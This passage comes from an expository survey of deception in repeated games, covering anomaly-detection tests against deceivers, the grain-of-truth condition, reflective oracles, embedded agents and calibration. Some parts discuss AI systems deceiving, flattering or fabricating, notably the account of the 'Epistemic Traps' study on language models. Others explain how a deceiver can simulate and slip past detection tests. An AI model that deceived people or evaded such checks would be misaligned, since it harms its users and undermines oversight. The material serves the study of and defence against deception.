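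The ℵ-IPOMDP therefore adds a rule that the agent should test whether any opponent it can conceive of explains what it has observed, and stop relying on its beliefs about the opponent if none does. The agent can detect a trick this way without understanding it. Alon and colleagues give the example of a customer who buys a can from a vending machine and then pulls the coin back out. The machine could detect the theft by comparing the number of coins with the number of cans sold. They take the idea partly from computer security, where systems flag users who behave unlike the owner of the account.

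The agent applies two tests to each type that it knows, after every round. One asks whether the opponent's actions are typical of that type. There are two versions of it:

- When a type acts the same way in every round regardless of what has happened, the agent compares frequencies. If the type should choose an action a fraction F of the time, the observed fraction must lie within δ × F of F, where δ sets how much deviation the agent allows.
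- When a type's behaviour depends on the history, the agent simulates 200 sequences of actions that this type might have produced and compresses each one with gzip, a standard program for shrinking files. It then compresses the real sequence. Repetitive sequences shrink more than varied ones. The real sequence passes if its compression ratio lies between the δ and 1 − δ percentiles of the simulated ratios.

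The frequency version works poorly on short records. A random sender should make each of the 11 offers about 9% of the time, so with δ = 0.3 the observed frequency must lie between 6.4% and 11.8%. Over 12 rounds, an offer passes only if it is made exactly once, which gives a frequency of 8.3%. Eleven offers made once each would fill only 11 of the 12 rounds, so even a random sender would always fail. To avoid this, Alon and colleagues let δ change with the length of the record.

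The other test uses the agent's total reward. The agent simulates how much it would have earned by now against each type and checks that its actual total lies between the ω and 1 − ω percentiles of the simulated totals. The test also fails if the agent has earned too much, although a designer could restrict it to losses. A larger δ makes the gzip version stricter, and a larger ω makes the reward test stricter.

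A type must pass both tests in every round. Once it has failed either of them, the agent never considers it again, on the assumption that opponents do not change type during a game. As long as at least one type survives, the agent plays as it normally would. When none is left, it switches to a policy that does not use its beliefs about the opponent:

- In a zero-sum game, it plays minimax, which means choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is best.
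- In a game where both sides can gain from cooperating, it stops cooperating for good. In the ultimatum game, it rejects every further offer.

The typicality test makes the deceiver vary its offers, and the reward test makes it give the receiver roughly the reward a random sender would. Even if the deceiver knows exactly how both tests work, it has to depart at some point from the type it is imitating to profit from deception.

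### What the defence achieved

Alon and colleagues simulated five values of δ combined with five of ω. They report 50 runs for each of the 25 combinations, though the caption of the figure with the average rewards says 20. The receiver faced a truly random sender or a deceiver of depth 1. Its average reward per round was:

| Sender | Without the tests | With the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Truly random | 0.5 | About 0.4 at the loosest settings, and much less at strict ones |
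| Deceiver with threshold 0.1 | 0.1 | Above 0.1 at most settings, and about 0.2 at the best |
| Deceiver with threshold 0.5 | 0.1 | Below 0.1, except when δ and ω are both 0.1 |

The two deceivers differ because of their thresholds. Truly random offers average 0.5, so by imitating them perfectly, the sender with a threshold of 0.1 would gain 0.4 on average, but the sender with a threshold of 0.5 would gain nothing. The second sender soon has to choose between making offers that do not benefit it and setting off the alarm. When it sets off the alarm, both sides lose most of what they could have earned.

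The first sender adapts because it can simulate the tests and predict when they will fail. It still poses as random, but it varies its offers and pays enough to stay within the limits for as long as this is profitable. The receiver then gets more than before, but the sender is also better at hiding its type. In some settings, the receiver earned less than half of what it would have earned without any tests, because the alarm ended the game early.

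With δ = 0.1 and ω = 0.3, the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. Alon and colleagues present such narrower gaps as a success, and they are if the aim is to discourage deceivers. But a gap can also narrow because both sides earn less, so the receiver's own reward better measures whether the defence protects it.

The main drawback is false alarms. If a test accepts everything between the 10th and 90th percentiles, a truly random sender fails it about one time in five. If it accepts only the 30th to 70th percentiles, the sender fails about three times in five. The receiver applies two tests in each of 12 rounds and never reconsiders a type that has failed, so the chance of a false alarm grows as the game goes on. In the simulations, this chance stayed below one half when δ and ω were both 0.1 and approached certainty when both were high. Alon and colleagues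 themselves call the mechanism overly aggressive.

Whether the defence is worthwhile therefore depends on which senders the receiver expects to meet. With the best settings, the receiver gains about 0.1 per round against a deceiver with a threshold of 0.1, but even with loose settings it loses about 0.1 against a random sender. If both figures apply to the same setting, the defence helps only when the receiver meets more of these deceivers than random senders.

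### Turning the trick on the deceiver

In an appendix, the paper tests the defence in a zero-sum game between Row and Column. Chance picks one of two payoff tables, with equal probability, and the same table applies for all 12 rounds. Row may know which one it is, but Column does not. Both see each other's moves after every round, but they learn their payoffs only at the end. Row's payoffs are:

| | First table: Left | Middle | Right | Second table: Left | Middle | Right |
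|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose the first table applies and Row knows it. What happens depends on how deeply the players reason:

1. A Row of depth −1 assumes that Column chooses at random. Top is then worth 2 on average and Bottom 2/3, so Row plays Top. A Column of depth 0 infers that the first table applies and plays Middle, and both get 0.
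2. A Row of depth 1 predicts this inference and plays Bottom, which is normally a sign of the second table. Column is taken in and plays Left, which would cost it nothing in the second table but costs it 4 in the first. In the simulations, Row finished an average of 7 points ahead, out of a possible 8 per round.
3. A Column of depth 2 predicts the bluff. It knows that Row is playing Bottom because the first table applies, so it plays Right and wins 2. Row cannot conceive of such a Column, and puts its odd choices down to noise.

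In the third case, Row stops bluffing when it is given the tests. It can use only the typicality test, because it does not see its payoffs during the game. A Column of depth 0 would hardly ever play Right here, so Row concludes that it is facing an unknown kind of opponent and switches to minimax. Top guarantees Row at least 0, while with Bottom it could lose 2, so it plays Top, just as an honest Row of depth −1 would. Column's best reply is Middle, and both get 0.

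### When a threat to punish is credible

When Row has no reliable model of Column, switching to minimax is in its own interest, because Top protects it whatever Column does. Column therefore has good reason to expect the switch.

The ultimatum game is different because punishing the sender also hurts the receiver. A receiver that rejects an offer of 0.1 in the last round gives up 0.1 and cannot influence any later offer. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium would exclude this threat, because no belief about the sender could make the rejection worthwhile. A receiver that was free to reconsider would accept, and a sender that knew this could ignore the threat.

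In the simulations, the threat is credible because the receiver cannot reconsider. Once every type has failed, the mechanism rejects all further offers, and the sender can predict this by simulating the receiver. This commitment resembles a seller's promise, in the theory of persuasion, to follow a reporting rule. A program whose code its opponents can inspect might be able to make such a commitment. Alon and colleagues also build on earlier work that modelled irritation in a repeated trust game, where a sufficiently irritated player stops cooperating entirely. A short temper may therefore make people's threats credible too.

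A commitment to punish deters an opponent only if the opponent knows about the threat in time and would lose more from the punishment than it gains from the deception. A deceiver that doesn't know about the mechanism will set off the alarm by accident, and punishing it then hurts the receiver without having deterred anyone. Deterrence also weakens towards the end of a game, when the deceiver has little future income to lose.

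Permanent punishment is especially harmful when the alarm is false. Alon and colleagues note that players who can communicate could start with a warning. They also suggest replacing the all-or-nothing verdict with a degree of confidence, so that the agent can respond more mildly to weaker evidence. The agent could also reason one level deeper after a surprise, but its opponent could do the same, and each further level would take more effort from both.

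A rival may also exploit the defence itself. In the preprint *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (2024), the same team acknowledges that a deeper agent can also manipulate the new policy, though the policy leaves it less room to do so. For example, a competitor that would benefit if two firms stopped trading could disrupt one firm's deliveries until the other's alarm went off.

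### What known opponent types leave untested

The simulated receiver has an exact model of all three types of ordinary sender, including the noise in their choices. If none of them fits, the only possible explanation in the simulations is an opponent of a different depth. In practice, an honest opponent may have unfamiliar payoffs or make more mistakes than expected, or the agent's model may be wrong. The tests would raise the same alarm in each case. Alon and colleagues suggest that such oversensitive tests might help explain paranoid thinking, in which people see hostile intent behind harmless surprises.

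A deeper opponent is not always hostile, and one that shares more than the receiver expects also fails the reward test unless the designer has restricted the test to losses. Even a shallower opponent can trigger the alarm, because an agent of depth k assumes that its opponent has a depth of exactly k − 1. The agent would not have this fault if it considered every lower depth, as in the cognitive hierarchy model.

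The paper also tests no sender with a depth above 1 in the ultimatum game, although Alon and colleagues expect similar results against deeper ones. The receiver's best settings depended on the sender, and it had no way to adjust them as it learned. The paper proposes similar checks for language models that might try to manipulate their users, but all its experiments use simulated players in two small games.

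Both games also have equal stakes in every round. In the ultimatum game, a deceiver that imitates a random sender perfectly has to give away half of the money on average, so the receiver loses nothing by failing to detect it. This can change when stakes vary, as with the seller who was honest about small items and lied about large ones. A deceiver in such a market can behave exactly like an honest seller until a large item comes up, and its record up to that point would pass both tests. The tests could detect the deception only after the buyer had paid for the large item.

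## Giving some probability to what the opponent really does

The receiver in the ultimatum game could never identify the sender that was exploiting it, because it had given that kind of sender probability zero from the start. The grain-of-truth condition rules out this failure. An agent's prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability, however small, to the strategies the other players actually follow.

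### Why a small probability is enough

The condition comes from *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993), which studies players in an infinitely repeated game. Each player knows its own payoffs, sees everyone's past actions, and chooses the best strategy given its beliefs about the others. It need not know the others' payoffs or think them rational. If every player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, the players eventually predict future play accurately, and their play gets arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

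The first of these conclusions follows from a short calculation. Let μ(h) be the probability that the true strategies give to a sequence of moves h, and ξ(h) the probability that the agent gives to it. If the agent's prior gives the true strategies weight w, then ξ is a weighted average that includes μ with weight w, so

ξ(h) ≥ w × μ(h), and therefore ln(μ(h) / ξ(h)) ≤ ln(1/w).

The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its moves, each given the moves before it, so the logarithm on the left is a sum with one term per round. The expected value of each term is a standard measure of prediction error, which is zero if the agent's probabilities for that round are exactly right and positive otherwise. The total expected error over any number of rounds is therefore at most ln(1/w), which is about 4.6 for w = 0.01.

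Suppose the opponent always shows heads, and the agent gave that strategy a weight of 0.01. Each round in which the agent gives heads a probability of 1/2 or less adds at least 0.69 to the total, so there can be at most six such rounds. The agent can give heads a probability below 0.9 in at most 43 rounds, however long the game lasts.

The step from accurate prediction to equilibrium is easier. Each player's strategy is a best reply to its own predictions, so once these are nearly right, it is nearly a best reply to what the others are doing. Aumann and Brandenburger had to assume that players know one another's conjectures, but here the players learn to predict one another from experience.

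Kalai and Lehrer's example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player believes that the other will cooperate until some round t, which may be infinite, or until somebody defects, and then defect for ever. A player with this belief does best to cooperate until just before it thinks the other will defect, and then defect. This strategy is of the same kind, so each player's beliefs give some probability to what the other really does, and the two end up either cooperating for ever or defecting for ever.

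The agent does not always have to give positive probability to the exact truth. Someone who thinks a coin's chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1 gives each exact value probability zero, but still learns to predict the tosses, because every small range around the true value has positive probability. It matters more that the game is endless, because in long games with a fixed end, Kalai and Lehrer's condition does not guarantee even approximate equilibrium.

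### A lie saved for a large sale

The bound limits the total error but not when it occurs, and a deceiver can choose the timing. In the earlier market, a few items are large, with gains and losses of 20 instead of 1. A buyer gives probability 0.99 to a seller who is always honest, and 0.01 to one who is honest about small items but calls every large item good. The seller is the second kind, so the buyer's prior contains a grain of truth.

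Both hypotheses predict the same reports on small items, so a hundred honest reports on them leave the probability that the seller is dishonest at 0.01. When the seller first calls a large item good, the buyer therefore believes it is good with probability 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.01), or about 0.98, and buys it. If the item is bad, the buyer loses 20. The buyer had given such a lie a probability of 0.01, so this one report uses up the whole allowance of 4.6. The buyer now knows the seller is dishonest and will not be fooled again, but this does not hurt a seller who planned to leave after one large sale.

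### Why rivals are hard to include

A designer usually can't satisfy the condition by listing every strategy that an opponent could plausibly use if the opponent is doing the same. The Future of Humanity Institute (2016), a research centre at Oxford, explained that the opponent's best strategy against an agent with a given list is usually not on the list. If the designer adds it, the agent behaves differently, and the opponent's best strategy changes too.

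Adding a single strategy to the list breaks even the prisoner's dilemma example. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, consider adding tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. The best reply to a player's beliefs is then no longer always on the list.

Nachbar (1997) formalised the difficulty as a theorem in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*. The theorem is easiest to see in matching pennies, where Row and Column each show heads or tails, Row wins if the coins match, and Column wins if they differ. Suppose each player has a list of strategies that the other might use, and can learn to predict any of them. Suppose also that any rule for choosing heads or tails appears on both lists or on neither. Let c be Column's best strategy given its beliefs, and suppose for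 now that c involves no randomising.

1. For Row's beliefs to contain a grain of truth, c must be on Row's list.
2. Because the lists are alike, Column's list includes a Row that also follows c, and so shows the same coin as Column in every round.
3. Column can learn to predict this Row. Once it has done so, its best reply is to show the opposite coin.
4. But c shows the same coin as this Row every time and loses every round. So c is not the best strategy for Column after all.

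The contradiction means that c cannot be on Row's list. Nachbar concludes that each player chooses a strategy that its opponent was certain it would not use. He proves this for many infinitely repeated games, if the players' beliefs satisfy a diversity condition he calls neutrality. A later draft, *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003), generalises the result by showing that no beliefs can combine learnability (a player can learn to predict every strategy it considers), consistency (the players' best replies are among the strategies considered) and diversity.

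A strategy that randomises could escape the argument above, since nobody can predict a fair coin. Nachbar's theorem therefore also requires a condition called purity. For every randomising strategy on the list, the list must also include a non-random one that only makes moves the randomising strategy plays with at least some minimum probability. If c randomises, Column must then consider that Row might follow the predictable version of c. Once Column has learned to predict that version, it should always show the opposite side to Row's, but c still sometimes shows the same side.

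Diversity is difficult to give up, because a cautious player has no reason to think a rival could use a rule but not its mirror image. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, weakens learnability instead. He shows that play can reach equilibrium if players can learn to predict optimal strategies, even if they cannot predict every strategy on the list. This is possible in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games, where players do well by matching actions. The result is less helpful to players of matching pennies, who lose by being predictable.

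In 2001, Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved another impossibility result by adding a little noise to the payoffs. Suppose a win with heads and a win with tails are each worth slightly more or less than 1 to a player, and only that player knows the exact amounts. Row is willing to randomise only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected payoff, which requires Column to show heads with one precise probability. If the amounts come from a continuous range, the chance of such a tie is zero. Row therefore strictly prefers one side in each round, and so does Column. If both players could predict each other, the one about to lose would switch. So players who act rationally on their beliefs fail to learn to predict each other, and their play does not settle into equilibrium.

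### A paradox about beliefs about beliefs

The results of Nachbar and of Foster and Young concern what players can learn. In 2006, Adam Brandenburger and Jerome Keisler found a limit on which beliefs a model can contain in the first place. They use "assume" in a special sense: a person's assumption is their strongest belief, from which all their other beliefs about the matter follow. They then consider this description:

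Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

Does Ann believe that Bob's assumption is wrong?

- Suppose that she does. According to Ann, what Bob assumes is that she has this very belief. She knows her own beliefs, so she must think that his assumption is right. That contradicts the supposition.
- Suppose that she does not. She still thinks Bob assumes that she does, and she knows that she doesn't. So she must think that his assumption is wrong, which is again a contradiction.

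Therefore, nobody can have the beliefs the sentence describes, although each part of it makes sense. Brandenburger and Keisler prove a formal version, which resembles Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that do not contain themselves. If players can use the same logical language as the theorist describing them, then for every model of their beliefs there is a statement that a player can think about but cannot assume.

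A rival cannot exploit the paradox directly, since it cannot hold the impossible beliefs either. But the paradox rules out one obvious way to guarantee a grain of truth, which is to include every expressible belief about beliefs. Theorists can avoid the problem by restricting the language, but then they have to decide which beliefs to leave out.

### Oracles that can answer at random

Two programs that try to predict each other by running each other's code never finish, because each run contains another run. Computer scientists often get around such limits by imagining an oracle, a device that answers questions no program can settle. The best-known kind, a halting oracle, reveals whether a program will ever stop. It can predict an isolated program, but not one with its own halting oracle, because that program could look up the prediction and do the opposite.

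Leike and colleagues use a different kind, called a reflective oracle, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. Given a program T, an input x and a number p, the oracle must answer yes if T outputs 1 on input x with probability greater than p, and no if the probability is less than p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may choose its answer at random. T itself may consult the oracle.

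Consider a program that queries an oracle about whether the program is more likely than not to output 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle would be wrong if it always answered yes, because the program would always output 0, and wrong if it always answered no, because the program would always output 1. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2. The oracle may answer at random only in that case, so there is no contradiction.

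A player in a repeated game can use the oracle as follows:

1. It asks about the opponent's program without running it. By varying p, it can find the probability of each move to any accuracy it likes.
2. From these probabilities it works out the value of each action, on a scale from 0 to 1. The values may be known only approximately, so the player cannot always tell whether two actions are exactly equal.
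3. To choose between actions a and b, it writes a program that outputs 1 with probability 1/2 + (V(a) − V(b)) / 2, where V is the value of an action. It then asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2.
4. If a is better, the oracle answers yes and the player chooses a. If b is better, the oracle answers no and the player chooses b. If they are equal, the answer may be random, but either choice is optimal.

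The set of all strategies that a program with access to the oracle can carry out includes every strategy that an ordinary program could follow. Because of steps 3 and 4, it also includes the best replies to beliefs about strategies in the set. A Bayesian player with a prior over the whole set therefore gives positive probability to other Bayesian players like itself, which solves the grain-of-truth problem.

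This set avoids Nachbar's theorem because it violates purity. It contains strategies that randomise in ways no predictable member of the set can imitate. One of them goes through a numbered list of all programs and, in round t, does the opposite of what the oracle reports about program t. Every predictable strategy in the set corresponds to some program on the list, so in some round it makes a move that the randomising strategy would never make in that round.

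Foster and Young's argument fails here for a different reason. The set is countable, meaning its members can be numbered, so it cannot cover a continuous range of payoffs. The oracle can also adjust the players' beliefs until two actions have exactly equal value. In matching pennies, the oracle's random answers then provide the even mixture of heads and tails that equilibrium requires. The solution therefore depends on exact ties, which Foster and Young had good reason to regard as fragile.

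### What the oracle costs

No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues prove that at least one is limit-computable, meaning that for each answer, a program can make a series of guesses that approach the right one. Nobody can tell how close any given guess is.

Their program works through a numbered list of all possible questions. At stage k, it proposes answers to the first k questions, with probabilities in steps of 1/2ᵏ, and runs the programs in those questions for k steps to look for contradictions. If it finds none, it adds another question at the next stage and makes the earlier answers more precise. If every way of continuing leads to a contradiction, it goes back and changes an earlier answer. Each stage has only finitely many options and at least one consistent path goes on forever, so the program goes back to change any given answer only finitely many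 times.

This makes the theory possible to approximate, but that helps little when an agent has a deadline. A trader who must decide today cannot know whether the program's current guess about a rival is nearly right or will soon change completely.

### Known games and unknown ones

Leike and colleagues stated that convergence to equilibrium in known repeated games followed immediately from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor (2025) acknowledge that the earlier paper had not fully stated or proved this result, and they prove it. They also remove a requirement that the players know each other to be Bayesian.

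When players do not know the game, a grain of truth is not enough. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two such players play matching pennies. Row repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, and Column always shows heads. Row wins two rounds in three and could win them all by always showing heads. But each player's prior makes it very probable that any departure from its present pattern will bring a payoff of zero forever. Both priors give the true game positive probability, but neither player ever runs the experiment that would reveal it. A deceiver could exploit such an agent by convincing it that the one test that would expose the deception is too dangerous to try.

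The remedy is to explore more than a strict maximiser of expected payoff would. In Thompson sampling, an agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. Leike and colleagues show that if all the players do this with a suitable prior, the probability that each player's strategy is close to a best reply approaches 1, even in an unknown game. The players may still be wrong about situations that never arise. Exploration also has a drawback in competition, because an agent that acts on a randomly drawn hypothesis will sometimes trust a seller that it believes is probably lying.

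More basically, Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see how a theorist could justify requiring all the players to use the same oracle. They suggest that a common oracle might be reasonable for members of a shared culture or for parts of a single mind. It seems least reasonable for rivals. The players may have different priors over strategies, but a common oracle still coordinates them because it resolves self-referring questions the same way for everyone, so the construction replaces one unexplained agreement between players with another.

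### Agents that predict themselves

A player that asks an oracle about other players can also ask about itself. Wyeth and colleagues apply their method to an agent that predicts its own later moves, as it would predict another agent's, instead of planning them. It chooses the current move that is best given that prediction.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds a theory of games on agents of this kind. An ordinary Bayesian agent has beliefs about an environment that contains everything except itself. The paper's "embedded" agent has beliefs about whole universes, each of which specifies how the agent will act and how everything else will respond. It updates on its own actions as well as its other observations, so its actions can be evidence about what others will do.

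This matters when agents resemble one another, perhaps because they are copies of the same AI model or because they have found similar solutions to the same task. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator 0. If the agent thinks that the other will make the same choice as it does with probability q, whichever choice that is, then

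- cooperating is worth 3q,
- defecting is worth q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − 3q.

Cooperating is better if q is greater than 2/3, and for an exact copy q is 1. Philosophers call this way of choosing evidential decision theory, because it treats an action as evidence about the world. Causal decision theory counts only an action's effects. The agent's choice does not cause its copy's choice, and defecting gives the agent 1 more whatever the copy does, so on this view the agent should defect. Classical game theory agrees with the causal view, but philosophers still disagree about which view is right.

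Meulemans and colleagues define a subjective embedded equilibrium as one in which each agent's strategy is a best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including its beliefs about itself and about how its behaviour relates to others'. They prove that embedded Bayesian agents converge to approximate equilibria of this kind if their beliefs contain a grain of truth. To meet this condition, the researchers use reflective oracles and a prior that covers all computable universes and favours simple ones. This prior also favours universes with similar agents, because a universe with two similar agents takes less space to describe than one with two unrelated agents.

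A rival can take advantage of an agent that expects others to resemble it. If the agent thinks q is 0.9, it values cooperation at 2.7 and defection at 1.3, so it cooperates. A rival that only pretended to run the same program can then defect and leave the agent with 0. In repeated play, the agent would see the defection and revise its belief. It is less clear that it would correct beliefs about actions it never takes, because an agent that always cooperates never sees what its rival would do if the agent defected. Meulemans and colleagues also define an embedded equilibrium that uses the true similarities between agents, but they claim convergence only for the subjective kind.

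### When the truth is not among the possibilities

An agent whose possible beliefs exclude the truth can still learn, but it learns whichever false belief fits best. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, use this idea to explain why AI systems might persist in flattery, fabrication and deception. They adapt a theory by the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo. An agent chooses an action a, and the true process Q determines the probabilities of its consequences. The agent does not know Q. It can represent only a set of models Q_θ, one for each value of θ, and none of them need be right. If it takes each action a with frequency π(a), its beliefs come to rest on the models that minimise

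Σₐ π(a) × D(Q(· | a) ‖ Q_θ(· | a)).

D is the measure of prediction error used earlier for the grain of truth. Because D is weighted by π(a), the agent judges its models only by the consequences of the actions it takes. An action is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if taking it repeatedly produces evidence under which it still looks best. Some behaviour cycles without settling, so the theory also defines a larger set of "rationalisable" actions, each of which is best under beliefs the agent could form by taking actions in the set. Under the theory's assumptions about learning, every action the agent keeps taking in the long run belongs to this set.

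According to Xu and colleagues, strategic deception can persist in two ways. It can be a "locked-in" equilibrium, or the agent's beliefs can be indeterminate. A seller deciding whether to lie about bad items can illustrate how a set of possible beliefs has such effects. Suppose a lie earns 1 if nobody detects it and costs 3 if somebody does, while honesty earns 0. If the chance of detection is p, a lie is worth (1 − p) − 3p = 1 − 4p, so lying pays only if p is below 1/4. The seller gets evidence about p only when it lies. Three sellers differ in the values of p that they can consider:

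| Values of p considered | Long-run behaviour if p is really 0.4 | Long-run behaviour if p is really 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.2 | Lies | Lies |
| 0.3 and 0.5 | Honest | Honest |
| 0.1 and 0.5 | Honest | Lies or stays honest, depending on its first beliefs and early luck |

When p is 0.4, the seller that considers only 0.1 and 0.2 loses an average of 0.6 per lie. Each detection shifts its belief towards 0.2, the value closer to the truth, but at 0.2 it still expects to gain 0.2 per lie. It therefore keeps lying, and would do so even if inspections were more frequent. The seller that considers 0.3 and 0.5 expects to lose by lying at either value, so it would stay honest even if nobody ever inspected anything. The seller that considers 0.1 and 0.5 can respond to evidence, but only if it lies often enough to collect some, so if it starts out honest, it never learns when detection is rare.

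Xu and colleagues conclude that developers should shape what an AI system is able to believe, so that no belief it can hold would justify unsafe behaviour. They claim that an agent's possible beliefs, rather than the size of the real penalties and risks, determine whether strategic deception persists. The example supports this claim for the risk of detection but not for penalties that the seller knows about, since a penalty above 4 would make even the first seller honest. The proposal is also awkward because it would keep a system honest by preventing it from learning the truth about inspection. An agent that later gained access to better models could lose that restriction.

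Xu and colleagues tested six families of language models and report that the models behaved as the theory predicted. This gives the theory some support, but models with different internal beliefs, or none, could behave the same way. The theory also assumes a single agent in an environment with fixed rules. But a human inspector who notices more lying will inspect more often, and a rival will change its strategy when it sees what the agent has failed to consider.

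### Whether to demand it of a real agent

The bound on prediction error is a good argument for broad priors. Reducing the weight on the truth from one in a hundred to one in a million raises the limit on total error only from 4.6 to 13.8. An agent with enough computing power should therefore include many unlikely kinds of opponent in its prior, particularly those that would do a lot of damage if overlooked.

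But the bound is much less useful if the prior has to cover everything. A common choice is to assign a weight of about 1/2ⁿ to a program that takes n bits to describe, so the total error can be as high as 0.69n. An opponent of 1,000 bits, about the length of one sentence, could then keep the agent's predictions no better than a coin toss for 1,000 rounds. Most negotiations end long before that, even though most real programs are far longer than 1,000 bits.

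An agent also cannot check whether its prior contains a grain of truth by looking only at its own beliefs, as it can with coherence. The answer depends on what the opponent is actually doing, which the agent is trying to find out. The tests of Alon and colleagues can reveal that none of the known types fits, but passing them does not prove that one is right.

The requirement is therefore reasonable for an agent facing opponents simpler than itself, such as a marketplace program dealing with sellers who use a few familiar tricks. The designer can list the tricks, add some variations, and expect the agent to learn which one it faces. Between rivals of equal ability, the known general solution requires both sides to share an oracle that no program can compute, so the requirement is better treated as an ideal. For such rivals, rules that an agent can follow without a correct prior, such as calibration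 and low regret, are more useful.

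## Calibration and resistance to exploitation as weaker rules

An agent cannot tell whether its prior contains a grain of truth, but it can compare its past forecasts with what happened. Several weaker rules require only that the agent's record be good in the long run, even if a rival chooses every move to spoil it. They do not restrict where the agent's beliefs come from or assume anything about its opponent.

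### A rival who spoils every forecast

A forecaster is calibrated if events to which it gives probability p happen in a fraction p of cases. To measure how far it falls short after T rounds, we can group the rounds by forecast:

C = Σₚ (n(p) / T) × |ρ(p) − p|.

Here n(p) is the number of rounds with forecast p, and ρ(p) is the fraction of those rounds in which the event happened. Suppose a forecaster gives probability 0.8 in 60 rounds and 0.2 in another 40, and the event happens in 42 of the first group and 8 of the second. The observed frequencies are 0.7 and 0.2, so the first forecast is off by 0.1 and the second is exactly right, and C is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. Under the standard definition, given in *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (2023), a forecasting method is calibrated if C approaches zero against every adversary, including one that adapts to past forecasts.

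No deterministic method can achieve this. If the forecaster computes its forecasts from the history with a fixed formula, a rival who knows the formula can prevent the event whenever the forecast is at least 0.5 and make it happen whenever the forecast is lower. The higher forecasts are then never followed by the event and the lower ones always are, so all of them are off by at least 0.5. C therefore never drops below 0.5, however long the forecaster keeps learning.

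### How randomising helps

In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated against any sequence of outcomes. The rival may know the method and all past forecasts, but it has to act before it sees the current random draw. A simple version works as follows:

1. The forecaster uses only the forecasts 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. For each one it keeps a running error, which grows by the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not) each time it uses that forecast. A positive error means that the forecast has been too high.
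2. The forecast 0 can never be too high, and 1 can never be too low. So somewhere between them there are two neighbouring forecasts of which the lower has not been too high and the higher has not been too low.
3. The forecaster picks one of these two at random, with probabilities that make their running errors cancel on average.
4. If the event happens, it tends to worsen the lower forecast's error and reduce the higher one's. If it fails, it does the opposite. These effects almost cancel whichever outcome the rival chooses, and a finer grid makes them cancel more closely.

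If the rival could see the draw before acting, it could spoil the record as before, so the protection depends on keeping the draw secret.

Calibration also takes a long time. With the classical method, the total error over T rounds grows like T^(2/3), so the average error shrinks like T^(-1/3), and making it ten times smaller takes about a thousand times as many rounds. *Efficient Sequential Calibration* (2026) lowers the 2/3 exponent slightly, but earlier work showed that no method can lower it to 1/2 for this measure of error.

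### What a calibration test misses

A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything useful. Someone who gives every item in the trading game a 0.3 chance of being good is perfectly calibrated. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) studies a receiver who tests a sender's forecasts for calibration, and notes that, by Foster and Vohra's result, even an uninformed sender can pass.

An informed sender can be calibrated while hiding much of what it knows. For example, the seller's best reporting rule from the theory of persuasion amounts to announcing a probability of 0.5 for every good item and for 3/7 of the bad ones, and 0 for the rest. These forecasts are calibrated, but a buyer who trusts them only breaks even.

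Tang, Fang and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration*, reach a similar result without assuming a common prior. They require only that forecasts be right on average over the cases in which the receiver takes each action. With a single receiver, a sender using their algorithm does as well as one who knows the prior. The test stops the sender from misstating the odds on average, but the sender can still withhold information when doing so is useful.

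A calibrated buyer can also lose money to a seller who chooses when to lie. This happened to the buyer who trusted a seller that was honest about small items but called every large one good. The buyer gave items called good a probability of 0.81, and 81% of them were good, so it was calibrated even though it lost money overall. If it had checked its calibration separately for large items, it would have learned that only 30% of those called good were good, and it would have declined them. Such checks help only for the categories the buyer thinks to examine.

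### Calibrated players and correlated equilibrium

Foster and Vohra (1997) showed that if all players make calibrated forecasts of the others' actions and choose best replies, the frequencies of play approach the set of correlated equilibria, a result restated in *A Geometric Proof of Calibration* (2009).

In the rounds where a player made a particular forecast and therefore chose action j, the others acted with the frequencies it gave, because the forecast was calibrated. No other action would have earned the player more on average in those rounds. Correlated equilibrium sets the same condition for j, but uses the mediator's distribution instead of the frequencies of past play. Aumann needed a common prior so that a single distribution would satisfy every player's conditions. Here the public record of play provides that distribution, and no player has to know the others' payoffs or hold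 beliefs that contain a grain of truth.

This conclusion is weaker than Kalai and Lehrer's because it concerns the frequencies of play rather than what players expect next. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, gives an example from a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the players take turns switching to the best reply to the other's current move. Play cycles forever through the six pairs of moves that are not ties. The frequencies of these pairs form a correlated equilibrium, but anyone who noticed the cycle could predict every move and win.

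### Two kinds of regret

Regret judges an agent by its payoffs instead of its forecasts, so a mistake about a large item counts for more than one about a small item. Let uₜ(a) be what action a would have earned in round t, given what the others did, and let aₜ be the action that the agent took. External regret compares the agent with the best single action:

max over a of Σₜ [uₜ(a) − uₜ(aₜ)].

Swap regret allows a different replacement for each action:

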